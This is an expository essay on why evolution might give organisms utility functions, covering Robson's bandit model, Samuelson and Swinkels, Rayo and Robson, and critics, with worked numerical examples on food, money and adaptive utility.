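In a two-armed bandit problem, a player chooses repeatedly between two slot-machine levers without knowing how well either one pays, and has to balance trying both against sticking with the one that looks better. In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson 2001), each lever pays out in consumption, and the rate of consumption determines how fast offspring arrive. The player gives each amount of consumption a utility that matches its effect on the expected number of offspring, instead of counting offspring.

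She then follows a simple rule, which Vromen describes. She alternates between the two levers and keeps track of how much more utility one has given her than the other. When the difference reaches a level fixed in advance, she switches permanently to the lever that is ahead. She needs no beliefs about probabilities. Robson shows that, whatever the levers yield, a player with this utility function and this rule will do as well as possible in expected offspring, provided she has a very large number of turns.

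Suppose an attempt to find food succeeds with probability 2/3 in one valley and 1/3 in another, the same odds as in the last example. The forager alternates between the valleys and settles on one once it is five meals ahead after equal numbers of attempts. She will pick the worse valley only about once in a thousand times and will need about 30 attempts on average, which takes a month at one attempt a day. If she applied the same rule to options A and B and counted children instead of meals, the odds would be the same, but she would need 30 rounds of childbirth and would have about 45 children before deciding.

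Robson also proves the converse. Any rule that leads an animal to the best choice for every possible pair of levers must produce choices that fit this one utility function. Suppose that no meals in a day are worth 0 to an animal's fitness, one meal is worth 6, and two meals are worth 8. One valley always provides one meal. The other provides two meals with probability 0.6 and none with probability 0.4. An animal that just counted meals would choose the second valley, which provides 1.2 meals a day on average. But the second valley is worth only 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 to its fitness, while the first is worth 6. Any other way of weighing different amounts of food against each other will also lead to the wrong choice for some pair of valleys.

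This half of the result is only about choices. Vromen points out that an animal whose behaviour is entirely hard-wired could satisfy it without anything in its brain that represents value. In Robson and Robalino's terms, this half establishes representational but not substantive utility.

Vromen's main complaint about the other half is that the rule isn't simple for the animal. Keeping an accurate running total over a long period takes a good memory, and he doubts that even modern people could do it without mistakes. He suggests that staying with an option after a satisfying result and switching after a disappointing one would have suited our ancestors better. This rule needs no memory of earlier results, but an animal that follows it may keep switching forever. In the two valleys, it would spend two thirds of its time in the better one and find food on 5/9 of its attempts, compared with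 2/3 if it always stayed in the better valley.

He concludes that Robson has explained why intelligence is useful, but not why utility is. The forager, however, needs both intelligence and utility. An animal that had a perfect memory but counted only births would do badly, and so would one that enjoyed its meals but forgot them at once.

There is also some evidence that the memory required is not exceptional. Robson cites a 1978 experiment by Krebs, Kacelnik and Taylor in which great tits faced a two-armed bandit problem. The birds gave up some expected reward at first to learn about the options, and came within 5% of the best possible result. He also describes an experiment in which people drew cards from four decks, two of which lost money on average. Healthy participants began to avoid the bad decks before they were aware of any reason to, so people may keep a rough score without consciously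 doing sums.

### What makes a good easy to learn from

Meals and births had the same odds in the two examples, so the difference came entirely from how often they happen. When a good arrives often, a person can run many trials in one lifetime. The examples leave out other advantages of learning from meals.

One advantage of intermediate goods is that they arrive promptly. The forager knows within hours whether the river had fish. A birth takes nine months, and if fitness means offspring adjusted for quality, she must wait until the child has grown up, and perhaps had children, to know how well she did. By then the hillsides may have changed. Sterelny's *From fitness to utility* describes foragers as acting with hours, days or perhaps a week in view, while farmers work for harvests months away and people today invest in educations and pensions that benefit them decades later.

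It is also easier to tell which action produced a meal than which produced a healthy baby. Fish in the net came from the river where she put the net. A baby's health could depend partly on any of the 800 or so meals its mother ate while she was pregnant, as well as on her sleep, her work, the father and luck. If these other influences double the spread of the results, she needs about four times as many trials to be equally sure.

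Even if a good is frequent, prompt and easy to trace to an action, the forager may learn nothing useful from it. The number of pebbles she picks up is an example. Food is worth learning about because it has led to more surviving children for a very long time, and selection can establish a taste for food only if this link is stable for generations. The forager has too few children to check the link herself by comparing how many she had when she ate well and when she ate badly.

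### When the link breaks

If the link between a good and fitness breaks, someone who learns quickly from the good does worse than someone who learns slowly from births. Suppose again that the forager compares two valleys, with success rates of 2/3 and 1/3, by trying each fifty times. She will choose the one with more food 99.97% of the time. Normally that valley is also the better one for having children, and produces offspring as option A does. But suppose that its food now carries a parasite that reduces fertility, so that it produces offspring as option B does, while the valley with less food produces them as A does. She will almost always choose the wrong valley, and will have about 4/3 offspring on average. A woman who tried each valley for one round of births would choose correctly two thirds of the time and have 14/9 on average.

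If food and fertility go together in a share r of lifetimes and are reversed in the rest, the woman who learns from meals has about r × 5/3 + (1 − r) × 4/3 offspring on average, again ignoring those from the trials. This is more than 14/9 only if r is above 2/3, so food can be the better guide even if it is sometimes wrong. If births were rarer or noisier, and so even harder to learn from, she would do better with food even at lower values of r.

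The link between an intermediate good and fitness is sometimes broken. Artificial sweeteners stimulate receptors on the tongue that evolved to detect digestible sugar, but they don't provide its energy. The sweetness of a diet drink is frequent, prompt and easy to attribute to the drink, so a person can quickly learn to reach for the can. Contraception has broken the link between sex and children. Rayo and Robson mention it as one reason why the way people choose may no longer serve their fitness, even if it did for hunter-gatherers. These wants could still have evolved because of their links to fitness. But if they were calculations about offspring, they should fade when a person knows that no offspring can result, and they usually don't.

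### The chess program

Robson compares intermediate goods to the pieces in chess. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not follow every line of play to the end of the game. It looked a limited number of moves ahead and scored the resulting position by the pieces each side had left and how well they were placed. Robson suggests that such scores could come from a statistical analysis of many complete games, so that a rook's score would reflect how much having a rook usually adds to the chance of winning. The total score plays the part of utility. The program chooses moves that lead to a high score within the next few moves, although the score itself does not count toward the result of the game.

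The chess argument is partly different from the bandit argument, which shows that births are too rare to learn from even in a very simple world. Chess shows that when a world is too complicated to plan to the end, even a player who wants only to win needs a nearer goal. The score for a rook also resembles the utility of a consequence in one of Savage's small worlds, since both are averages over everything that might happen afterwards.

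The averages can mislead in the same way. Sometimes a chess player can win by giving away her queen. A program whose search finds the loss of the queen but not the checkmate eight moves later will reject the winning move, because it relies on the usual link between having a queen and winning, which does not hold in this position. Looking further ahead would solve the problem. Likewise, a person who could foresee all the effects of her meals on her descendants would not need to like food.

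The chess comparison is weaker as an explanation of why people want things. Deep Blue's programmers chose its scores to help it reach checkmate, and a human player who values her queen also knows why. A person eating dinner may have no idea that food has anything to do with fitness. The comparison shows why a stand-in for a distant goal is useful, but people could use one knowingly, as they use money. According to the small-sample argument, though, they could not have worked out from their own lives how much each stand-in was worth.

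### Many specialised mechanisms

Vromen's broadest criticism is that Robson compares only two designs and ignores other evolutionary accounts of the mind. Heredity fixes behaviour completely in one design, while in the other it fixes only utilities and the individual reasons freely about how to satisfy them. Vromen describes a third, from the work of evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and John Tooby and from Gigerenzer's research on simple rules. On this view, people inherit many specialised mechanisms, each for a particular kind of situation, such as finding food, choosing a mate or avoiding predators. Behaviour can still be flexible, because different circumstances trigger different mechanisms.

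His evidence includes an experiment in which many people fail to apply a simple rule of inference to an abstract puzzle, but do much better when the same puzzle asks them to catch someone cheating on an agreement. Cosmides and Tooby take this as a sign that people have a special mechanism for detecting cheats. They argue that a mechanism designed for one problem will usually solve it more efficiently than a general one.

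If they are right, the division between inherited wants and learned beliefs is too simple. A single mechanism might produce both the belief that a stranger is cheating and the desire to punish him. People would also find some lessons much easier to learn than others, whereas Robson's forager learns equally well about any two levers. And these mechanisms might produce and revise a preference for a particular food during a person's life, rather than starting from a fixed one.

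Which design did better in the past depends partly on how often our ancestors met new problems. Vromen recognises this, and says that evolutionary psychologists emphasise recurring problems while Robson emphasises novelty. The designs would be hard to tell apart by watching people make everyday choices. In a defence of economic models that Sterelny sets out, people are probably "bundles of kludges", whose habits come close to ideal rationality in important and familiar situations but can fail in the unfamiliar ones that experimenters create. So a shopper who chooses sensibly among foods might have a utility function in her head, or only a set of good habits.

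The small-sample argument applies whether people rely on specialised mechanisms or general reasoning. A specialised mechanism for finding food also needs some way to tell whether a day's foraging went well, and births would be just as rare and slow a signal for it. Vromen's account is therefore a stronger objection to Robson's picture of how people choose than to his explanation of why they care about food.

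Vromen also complains that Robson offers no historical evidence. Nobody has shown that our ancestors faced anything like a two-armed bandit, or that they competed with creatures whose behaviour was completely fixed. He allows that Robson's conclusions may still be correct. The premise that offspring are too few to learn from needs no fossil record, since it follows from how few children people have. It is harder to establish that inherited tastes did better than the available alternatives for human ancestors, though experimenters can test versions of this claim in populations that evolve quickly.

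## Why evolution rewards actions as well as results

A forager can often see whether game is plentiful or a rival is guarding a carcass, and she may have a rough idea of how much her survival depends on her next meal. If she wanted only to survive and have children, she could use these impressions to decide when to eat. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection would still give her a taste for eating, because the taste makes up for mistakes in how she forms beliefs from these impressions.

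### One choice and two signals

In the model, a person makes a single decision, whether to accept or reject an option such as a chance to eat. She succeeds, meaning she survives long enough to reproduce, with probability p if she accepts and q if she rejects. Both probabilities vary from one occasion to another. If they never varied, selection could make the better action pleasant, and she would need no beliefs.

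She cannot see p or q, but she gets a noisy signal about each and turns it into an estimate. The crucial restriction is that she must use the same rule for every signal. She therefore treats two equally strong signals alike, wherever they come from, whereas a good statistician would revise an opinion more after reading ten years of rainfall records than after hearing a rumour. Samuelson and Swinkels admit that no real person is so limited, but they think that people's ways of forming beliefs must be coarse compared with the range of situations they face.

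Success gives her a utility of 1 and failure a utility of 0. Accepting the option also gives her a utility of y, whether or not she goes on to succeed. If y is zero, she eats only because she thinks it will help her survive. If y is positive, she enjoys her food as well. Her chance of success would be highest if she accepted whenever

p − q > 0,

but she actually accepts whenever

y + her estimate of (p − q) > 0.

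Samuelson and Swinkels look for the y that gives her the best chance of success, since people with that y will eventually outnumber the rest. They prove that the best y makes her indifferent exactly when her signals, properly interpreted, imply that accepting and rejecting are equally good. If she already interprets every signal correctly, that y is zero. She will still make some mistakes because the signals are noisy, but no other y would reduce them. If she interprets signals badly, a y of zero, which rewards results alone, is best only by coincidence. Samuelson and Swinkels infer that people, who enjoy many things besides having descendants, must process information imperfectly in many ways.

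"Flawlessly" is slightly stronger than the mathematics requires. Someone who is equally over-optimistic about eating and not eating will still compare the two correctly. Samuelson and Swinkels show that she needs no taste for eating itself as long as a signal of any given strength implies the same chance of success whichever action it concerns.

### Only the close decisions matter

A simplified version of the model, which is not in their paper, shows how strong the taste should be. Suppose the true benefit of eating, p − q, varies from one occasion to the next around an average of m, following a bell curve. The forager's impression of the benefit equals the true benefit plus some bell-shaped noise that averages zero, and she takes this impression at face value. The best taste for eating is then

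y = m × (variance of the noise) / (variance of the true benefit).

If m is 0.02, eating raises her chance of success by two percentage points on average. If the noise also has three times the variance of the true benefit, y should be 0.02 × 3 = 0.06.

A statistician who knew these figures would give her impression a weight of 1/4 and the long-run average a weight of 3/4. If her impression was that eating had no benefit, she would still estimate the benefit at 3/4 × 0.02 = 0.015 and eat. She would refuse only if her impression fell below −0.06, because 3/4 × 0.02 + 1/4 × (−0.06) = 0. The forager doesn't know these figures, but with a taste of 0.06 she also refuses only if her impression falls below −0.06, so she makes the same choices as the statistician.

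A slightly stronger taste for eating changes what the forager does only when she is close to indifferent, and in those cases she underestimates the benefit of eating. Her best taste is therefore above zero, even though her impressions in this example are right on average. Samuelson and Swinkels make the same point with a person who overestimates the benefit on average and still needs a push towards accepting. If the forager's impressions were 0.03 too high on average, her best taste would fall only to 0.03.

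The gain from such a taste can be tiny. Suppose the standard deviation of the true benefit is 0.1 and her chance of success without eating is 50%. With no taste for food, her overall chance of success is 53.06%, and with the best taste it is 53.15%. Even so, if people with and without the taste start out equally common and are otherwise alike, those with it will outnumber those without it by about five to one after a thousand generations.

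The formula also suggests that a taste should be overwhelming when a person's impressions contain almost no information, because the best y is then very large. Samuelson and Swinkels mention blinking, which people can put off for only a few seconds, however good their reasons seem. People have probably rarely had reliable evidence that not blinking was a good idea. At the other extreme, an action may need no reward of its own if people understand what it leads to and already want that. For example, someone who enjoys sex and knows that courtship leads to it doesn't have to enjoy courtship.

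### When better reasoning does not help

Selection can't always make up for a missing taste by improving the rule that turns signals into beliefs. Samuelson and Swinkels give an example in which a better rule does nothing for a person who has no taste for the action. Suppose the forager can tell exactly how likely she is to succeed if she eats, and that this chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Her chance without eating is always 1/3, but she doesn't know this, and her signal about it is a random number between 0 and 1.

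With no taste for food, she eats whenever the first signal is higher than the second. Any rule that turns stronger signals into higher estimates leads to the same choices. She succeeds half the time, no better than if she always ate. If she takes signals at face value, her best taste for eating is 1/3, which raises her success rate to about 52.5%. Someone who knew that the second signal was worthless and that q was always 1/3 would succeed about 55.6% of the time. A taste therefore only partly makes up for the missing knowledge here, whereas in the bell-curve example it did so fully.

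A carefully shaped rule can make zero the best available y for one value of q. But at every other value, the rule would have to be combined with a taste, so the rule alone would not be enough for a person who faces many kinds of situations.

The best y can also be negative. In another of their examples, the person's signals about both actions are right on average, and the two actions are equally good on average. But accepting is occasionally an excellent idea, and she then accepts without hesitation. In the remaining close decisions, accepting succeeds only about 18% of the time, compared with 25% for rejecting. She therefore does better with some dislike of accepting, even though she has no overall bias for the dislike to correct.

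### The steak on the table

Samuelson and Swinkels next consider someone who faces two kinds of choice, because she sometimes has a steak in front of her and sometimes has to hunt for one. They suppose that herds and hunting methods changed quickly in the human past but that people could observe those changes. A hunter who thought a trip too dangerous was therefore quite likely to be right. The value of eating was more stable, because famine could follow even many years of plenty, so someone who thought she could safely skip a meal was quite likely to be wrong.

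If eating steak had the same utility when people decided whether to hunt as when they already had a steak in front of them, it would be hard to get both decisions right. If the utility were high, they would go on hunts that they had good reason to avoid, and if it were low, they could refuse food that they needed. In Samuelson and Swinkels's solution, people get moderate pleasure from eating steak and feel discomfort at leaving one uneaten. They feel this discomfort only when they have a steak in front of them, so it does not encourage hunting. Samuelson and Swinkels call such preferences choice-set dependent, because the utility of what a person chooses depends on what else she could have chosen.

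In the formal model, z is the utility of rejecting a salient option, one that stimulates the senses reliably enough for selection to have attached a utility to it. A steak sizzling on a grill is salient, unlike one in the grocer's freezer. The agent's incentive to eat is y for a steak she would have to hunt for and y − z for one she can see and smell.

In one of their examples, the person's chance of success is 1/2 if she rejects the option, though her signal about this chance is pure noise. If she accepts, her chance averages 9/16 whether the option is hunting or eating a steak on the table, and she can observe its exact value each time. Knowing the exact value is more useful for hunting, where the chance varies from 1/8 to 1, than for the steak, where it varies only from 3/8 to 3/4. The best utilities are y = 1/8 and z = −1/4, which give a push of 1/8 towards hunting and 3/8 towards eating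 the steak.

The table applies these utilities to someone who thinks her chance of success is 0.4 if she eats steak and 0.6 if she doesn't. Both estimates are invented.

| What happens | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| She stays at home with no steak in sight | 0.6 |
| She hunts a steak and eats it | 0.4 + 0.125 = 0.525 |
| She eats the steak on the table | 0.4 + 0.125 = 0.525 |
| She leaves the steak on the table | 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35 |

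She will not go hunting, but if someone puts a steak in front of her, she will eat it and wish it had never appeared. Samuelson and Swinkels describe the same ranking for cashews. People are happiest with no nuts in sight, less happy eating them, and least happy looking at them without eating any.

Avoiding temptation can make sense even for someone who knows she will resist it. If the woman put her chance of success without the steak higher, at 0.9, she would refuse it, because refusing would give her a utility of 0.65 and eating it only 0.525. But she would still rather be in a room with no steak, where her utility would be 0.9. Self-control problems are often explained by present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. Present bias can't easily explain why junk food is harder to resist on the table than in the cupboard, since it is available within a minute either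 way.

Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that present bias may have evolved for a similar reason. The pleasure of eating a steak is immediate, while its effects on survival come later, so extra weight on the present strengthens a person's taste for steak relative to her beliefs. When she decides whether to hunt, nearly all the consequences lie in the future, so the bias changes little and her beliefs about the hunt keep their influence.

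This account assumes that people had better information about hunting than about eating. Samuelson and Swinkels give plausible reasons to expect this but no measurements. They also describe a case where the pattern reverses, and the best tastes discourage the option the person knows more about without affecting the other. Their theory predicts that unchosen options will often affect utility, but to predict how, we would need to know what information our ancestors had. It also assumes that selection could not attach a separate utility to every step of a hunt, although they accept that a fear of predators and a dislike of exertion could partly serve that purpose. The theory doesn't settle whether someone with such preferences can satisfy Savage's axioms.

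### Ancestral and local information

For Samuelson and Swinkels, tastes make up for faulty reasoning. Rayo and Robson show in their 2012 working paper that tastes can also help someone who reasons perfectly but lacks information. In their model, a person chooses an action x, and her fitness depends on x and on an unknown state of the world, σ. Two clues give information about the state. The first, s, comes from features of the world that stay the same over many generations, such as the energy value of fatty food. The second, t, is local, such as the position and strength of the prey in front of a hunter.

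Nature is again the principal and knows s. The individual inherits a utility function and knows only t when she acts on it. The question is whether there is a utility function that will always lead her to the action that someone who knew both s and t would choose.

This would be easy if she could inherit knowledge of s, because she could then want only offspring and work out the rest. It would also be easy if her tastes could prescribe an action for every value of t, like a full set of inherited routines. Rayo and Robson think neither is realistic. Nobody is born knowing whether a possible partner's immune system would combine well with her own in their children, but partners with compatible immune systems seem to smell good to each other. A cold drink is more pleasant to someone who is hot, but people's tastes don't respond to every local fact in this way.

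Rayo and Robson prove that the following utility function works for every s and t:

utility = offspring + α(x, s),

where α (alpha) is a taste for the action itself. The theorem assumes that higher values of s and t make higher states more likely, and that a higher state makes it more worthwhile to do more of the action. It also assumes that doing more brings diminishing returns. If there are several actions, doing more of one must never make it less worthwhile to do more of another.

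In slides from the same year, Rayo and Robson show how to construct the taste. For each amount x, they find the local signal that would make x the best choice for someone who also knew s. Someone who had that signal but did not know s would usually expect to have more or fewer offspring by doing slightly more than x. The taste for doing slightly more must exactly offset this expected change, so that she stops at x.

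For example, let x be how much more time than usual a forager spends fishing, and let the state σ be how much better than usual it is to fish. Suppose her fitness, relative to its usual level, is σx − x²/2. The state follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and s and t each equal the state plus independent noise with the same mean and variance. These figures are simpler than the ones Rayo and Robson use.

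If the forager knows only t, she expects σ to be t/2 and would maximise her expected offspring by choosing x = t/2. Someone who knew both clues would expect σ to be (s + t)/3, and would choose that amount. To find the right taste, note that x is the best choice when t = 3x − s. A forager with that signal expects σ to be (3x − s)/2, so she expects to gain (3x − s)/2 − x = (x − s)/2 for each small unit of extra fishing. The taste must add (s − x)/2 per unit to cancel this, which gives

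α(x, s) = sx/2 − x²/4.

Her expected utility is then tx/2 − x²/2 + sx/2 − x²/4, which is highest at x = (s + t)/3, as required. The table shows her choices when s is 1.

| Local signal t | Her choice if she wants only offspring | Her choice with the inherited taste |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3.5 | 1.75 | 1.5 |

The taste is strongest for the amount that matches s, so she fishes more when she would otherwise have chosen less than 1, and less when she would have chosen more. Averaged over many environments, her fitness would be 1/4 above its usual level either if she wanted only offspring and relied on t, or if she ignored t and followed a routine based on s. With the taste, it is 1/3 above.

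The second row of the table is relevant to why people give up offspring for other goods. When t is 0.5, the forager expects σ to be 0.25. By her own estimate, fishing for 0.5 instead of 0.25 reduces her expected offspring by about 0.03, but she does it anyway because she likes fishing. Someone who also knew s would expect σ to be 0.5 and calculate that she gains about 0.03 offspring. She appears to sacrifice offspring only because she does not know what her ancestors' experience implies. But a modern woman who gives up children for a career may be making a real sacrifice, if the conditions that shaped her wants no longer hold.

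The taste should be stronger when the ancestral clue is more precise than the local one. In Rayo and Robson's main example, where the individual starts with no idea of the state, the weight on the taste equals the precision of the ancestral clue, s, divided by the precision of the local clue, t. The weight is 3 if s is three times as precise as t, and 1/3 if t is three times as precise as s. They illustrate this with a hiker crossing Baffin Island who worries more about polar bears than about rivers, although rivers are the greater danger overall because she has to cross so many. She has many good reasons to cross a river but few to approach a large animal with fangs, whatever the local circumstances. This is only an anecdote, but it shows why the strength of a fear need not match the size of the danger.

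### What the individual has to know

Some of the theorem's assumptions are demanding. A hungry forager who has already caught plenty of fish gains less from picking berries, which breaks the condition about several actions. This simple kind of taste may still work in such cases, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. For finite lists of states and signals, Rayo and Robson show that a suitable utility function nearly always exists if there are at least as many states as local signals, although it may be more complicated.

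The individual in the model also knows how her fitness depends on the action and the state, and she works out the correct probabilities from her local signal. This is odd for someone whose tastes are supposed to make up for not knowing what food does for her. But she need not think about offspring at all. Rayo and Robson point out that her utility can be divided up in more than one way. In the fishing example, her utility equals σx + sx/2 − 3x²/4. If σx is something she can see, such as the size of her catch, she could want fish, enjoy fishing and dislike long hours. She would then make the same choices without any idea of how fish affect her fitness.

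### Whether a taste is easier to inherit than a belief

Both models assume that a taste is easier to inherit than the knowledge that would make it unnecessary. Rayo and Robson's theorem does not support this assumption, since they accept that a person who knew s and wanted only offspring would do just as well. They say humans may have ended up with tastes by historical accident.

Samuelson and Swinkels argue that evolution can instill a liking more easily than the corresponding knowledge. Selection can spread a liking for carrots or fat, however complicated the chemistry behind their benefits. To inherit the knowledge instead, a person would need a brain with built-in facts about vitamin A, its effects on the body, and the effects of those on reproduction. Random mutation would have to get many more things right at once. Similarly, mutations can easily make the urge for sex stronger or weaker,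 but it is much harder for them to build in the knowledge that a random sexual encounter has about a 2% chance of leading to a birth, or that this chance depends on age and health.

They also compare nutrition with grammar, citing the psychologist Steven Pinker's view that people are born with some basic knowledge of grammar. A fairly complete account of basic grammar would take a couple of dozen pages, while a summary of what scientists know about nutrition would take thousands and would probably still be a worse guide to eating than people's tastes.

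The comparison is suggestive, but it is between a taste and a full scientific explanation. The belief that fatty food helps people survive fits in one sentence, and a person could act on it without knowing why it is true. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, someone who has no taste for food but always overestimates the benefit of eating by 0.06 makes the same choices as someone with a taste of 0.06. They require a single rule for all signals, which excludes a bias that applies only to eating, but they allow a taste that applies only to eating. The model therefore assumes, rather than shows, that tastes are easier to inherit than beliefs. The grammar example may even count against their argument, because if people can inherit a few dozen pages of grammar, they might also inherit a few sentences about food.

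A better reason to expect tastes is that experience can mislead people. Someone who inherited the belief that she should always eat when she can might abandon it after twenty years of plenty, just before a famine. A taste for food would survive those years because it doesn't depend on what she believes about famine. An inherited belief could protect her as well only if it also resisted evidence, and it would then work much like a taste.

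Samuelson and Swinkels apply similar reasoning to fear. Many people remain afraid of a snake after hearing that it is harmless, but few are afraid of mushrooms, although some mushrooms are deadly. Suppose crossing a snake-infested swamp carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite and otherwise does no harm, while eating a poisonous mushroom kills 2 people in 1,000 and makes the others ill. The mushroom is twice as dangerous on the first try, but anyone who survives it learns to stop. Someone who wrongly believes the swamp is safe would get no warning before a fatal bite, and would have a 63% chance of dying over a thousand crossings. A fear that persists despite reassurance is therefore more useful for snakes than for mushrooms.

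### Whether strong tastes track fitness

If tastes compensate for ignorance, they may not be strongest for the things that matter most to fitness. Rayo and Robson took this idea furthest in a later version of their paper, issued by the Cowles Foundation at Yale in 2013 and revised in 2014. As of January 2026, the EconPapers catalogue still listed only working-paper versions. In the revised abstract, Rayo and Robson reject the common view that people want a thing in proportion to its contribution to fitness, and write that the preference is "determined by the individual's degree of ignorance" about how much the thing matters. An undated seminar abstract for the same work, in Tinbergen Institute's *CREED Seminars Amsterdam*, makes the more cautious claim that both an outcome's importance and ignorance of that importance shape the preference.

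The cautious version fits the models better. In the bell-curve example, the best taste for an action is its average benefit multiplied by a measure of how poor the person's information about it is. If her information about two actions is equally poor, she should have a stronger taste for the one that has usually done more for fitness. She should dislike an action that has usually been harmful. But if she understands one action much better than another, she may need only a weak taste for it, even if it matters more for fitness.

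In *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, a technical report from the firm Bayesian Intelligence, Korb and Brumley (2015) accept that utilities evolved to fill gaps in people's predictions, but deny that utilities must therefore be unrelated to fitness. That would follow only if prediction errors were random. If people instead underestimate both the benefits of good actions and the harm of bad ones, selection would favour pleasure in the good actions and dislike of the bad ones, as most people would expect.

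This criticism is sound, but it applies better to Rayo and Robson's 2014 abstract than to Samuelson and Swinkels. Korb and Brumley also accuse Samuelson and Swinkels of assuming that utility and fitness are unrelated, yet Samuelson and Swinkels say that an option with a high expected value will tend to have a high utility. They deny only that expected value is all that counts. Korb and Brumley also describe the best utility as one that exactly cancels the person's error, whereas the original result concerns only her close decisions.

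Korb and Brumley also call it absurd to suppose that evolution would not use memory in adapting utility, and they complain that Samuelson and Swinkels limit people to what they can perceive at the moment. The signals in the model could include memories, since Samuelson and Swinkels mention knowledge of whether game is plentiful. But the model fixes a person's utilities at birth, so it leaves out tastes that change with experience.

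To support their case, Korb and Brumley simulated a population of agents who chose between two actions and passed on their utilities, with small mutations, to their offspring. Averaged over 30 runs, the correlation across individuals between utility and number of offspring was about 0.012 when agents underestimated the better action, −0.013 when they overestimated the worse one, and close to zero when they predicted accurately. The first two differ from zero by more than chance would explain, but a correlation of 0.012 accounts for only about 0.014% of the variation in offspring. They also compared individuals who differ in how much they like one action, but they would need to compare different actions to test the disputed claim that people have stronger tastes for the actions that matter more.

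Korb and Brumley also suggest a history, which they call speculative, that would explain why tastes track fitness. Feelings can drive an animal to act without memory or learning, so they probably evolved before the ability to predict. Early animals that enjoyed harmful things would have died out, so tastes would already have matched fitness when prediction appeared. In further simulations, Korb and Brumley let utilities and predictions start evolving at different times. Agents ended up with a stronger liking for one of the actions when its utility had evolved first. With accurate predictions that never changed, the average liking reached 0.74, although on Samuelson and Swinkels's theory accurate predictors need no such liking.

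This result probably arose because Korb and Brumley kept the chances of success constant within each run. Once an agent always chooses the better action, an even stronger liking for it does no harm, so mutations can keep increasing it. Samuelson and Swinkels excluded this case as trivial. A closer test would vary the chances from one decision to the next, so that an agent with too strong a liking would sometimes choose the worse action and leave fewer offspring.

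## Food, wealth and status compared

Food, wealth and status have all helped people to leave descendants, but people may want them for different reasons. Enjoying dinner is reason enough to eat it, whereas people who want a pay rise can usually say what they would spend it on. Status is harder to classify, because people who take pride in their rank also gain from it. The three goods also differ in how quickly people notice them, how closely they have tracked reproduction, and whether people still want them when they no longer help with it.

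### Food

Food is the clearest example of a primary good. In a 2003 study by Gibson and Wardle, four-year-olds tended to prefer the fruits and vegetables with more energy per gram, although children that age know nothing about calories. In 2018, Brunstrom and colleagues reported a similar pattern among adults for foods ranging from cucumber to chocolate.

People need not inherit a liking for each flavour, because an animal that can detect the energy in food could learn to like whatever flavour comes with it. When experimenters put fat directly into the stomachs of mice, the animals' dopamine levels reflected the calories, although the mice had tasted nothing. Human pleasure in food also depends on more than flavour. Robson and Robalino cite a 2017 experiment by Tuulari and colleagues, in which eating a meal released natural opioids in the brain whether or not the meal tasted good. Food therefore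 gives quick feedback in more than one way.

Food has an obvious link with reproduction, since nobody can bear or raise children without it. In studies, hunter-gatherers such as the Ache of Paraguay mostly choose foods that yield a lot of energy for the time it takes to catch and prepare them.

Where food is plentiful, the same tastes can do harm. About 77% of Americans eat more saturated fat, the kind found in meat and dairy, than their government recommends. The usual evolutionary explanation is mismatch, meaning that people inherited a liking for fat from ancestors who seldom had too much of it, but can now buy it cheaply. Trans fats are a clear example, because they were rare until manufacturers began adding hydrogen to vegetable oil. In an experiment with about 60 volunteers, three weeks on a diet high in trans fat raised harmful cholesterol and lowered the protective kind, compared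 with a diet high in unsaturated fat. Selection has not had time to give people a distaste for trans fats, so biscuits made with them still taste good.

The mismatch explanation is less useful for saturated fat. Researchers disagree about how much saturated fat contributes to heart disease, and some blame carbohydrates and lack of exercise instead. The Tsimane of Bolivia, who hunt, fish and grow crops, have the lowest reported levels of coronary artery disease of any population. But they differ from Americans in both diet and exercise, so comparing the two groups can't separate the effects of each. Any of these causes would count as a mismatch, so the explanation covers why people might enjoy a harmful food but doesn't predict which foods are harmful. Heart disease also tends to kill people after they have finished having children, so a taste for food that causes it may reduce their fitness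 very little.

### Money as a means

If money is a secondary good, people should stop wanting it when it stops buying things, and they mostly do. When a government cancels a banknote, its owner soon loses interest in it. By contrast, a diet drink still tastes sweet to someone who knows it contains no energy.

On the opposing view, people come to want money for itself, as some misers seem to. Rayo and Robson cite subtle differences between the brain's responses to money and to sex, but these are weak evidence against this view, because money and sex differ in many other ways. Identical responses would not have settled the matter either, because pleasures as different as food and music activate similar circuits, according to a survey by Berridge and Kringelbach that Robson and Robalino cite. The cancelled banknote is a more direct test, because it changes only what the money can buy.

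People can count money exactly and often receive it every week or month, so they can easily learn which actions bring it in. Its link with reproduction is looser than food's. Von Rueden and Jaeggi (2016), in *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies*, found that wealthier men had somewhat greater reproductive success, and that wealth mattered about as much as hunting skill or political influence. They note that several studies of modern industrial societies find a modest link between a man's wealth and his fertility, largely because poor men are more likely to remain childless.

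### Why satisfaction with a higher income fades

People who become richer often find that the satisfaction wears off. Robson and Robalino explain this with a model of adaptive utility, in which the brain adjusts its scale of value to the options a person faces. They compare the brain to a voltmeter. The needle barely moves if the range is too high and hits the end of the dial if it is too low, so the user must choose a range that suits the voltage.

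In the model, a person chooses between two options, each with a value between 0 and 1. She has N thresholds that divide this range into N + 1 intervals, and she sees only which interval each option falls into. If both fall into the same interval, she guesses and picks the worse one half the time. The utility of an option is the number of thresholds it passes.

She makes the fewest mistakes when an outcome is equally likely to fall into any of the intervals. Her chance of choosing the worse option is then 1/(2(N + 1)), or 5% with nine thresholds. This arrangement puts more thresholds where outcomes are common, so she can make fine distinctions there. She does not need to know how common each outcome is to place the thresholds well. Whenever an outcome falls into an interval, the thresholds on either side move slightly closer together, and in time this rule brings them near their best positions.

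Robson and Robalino simulate someone with nine thresholds whose prospects suddenly improve. At first every outcome between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and then high outcomes become much more common. The table gives figures calculated from their assumptions.

| Stage | Average utility | Chance of choosing the worse option |
|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 4.5 | 5% |
| Just after it | 7.8 | 14% |
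| After the thresholds have adjusted | 4.5 | 5% |

An outcome worth 0.85 passes eight of the old thresholds but only four of the new ones. She ends up no more satisfied than before, although her circumstances are permanently better. But if her thresholds had not moved, she would have kept making nearly three times as many mistakes.

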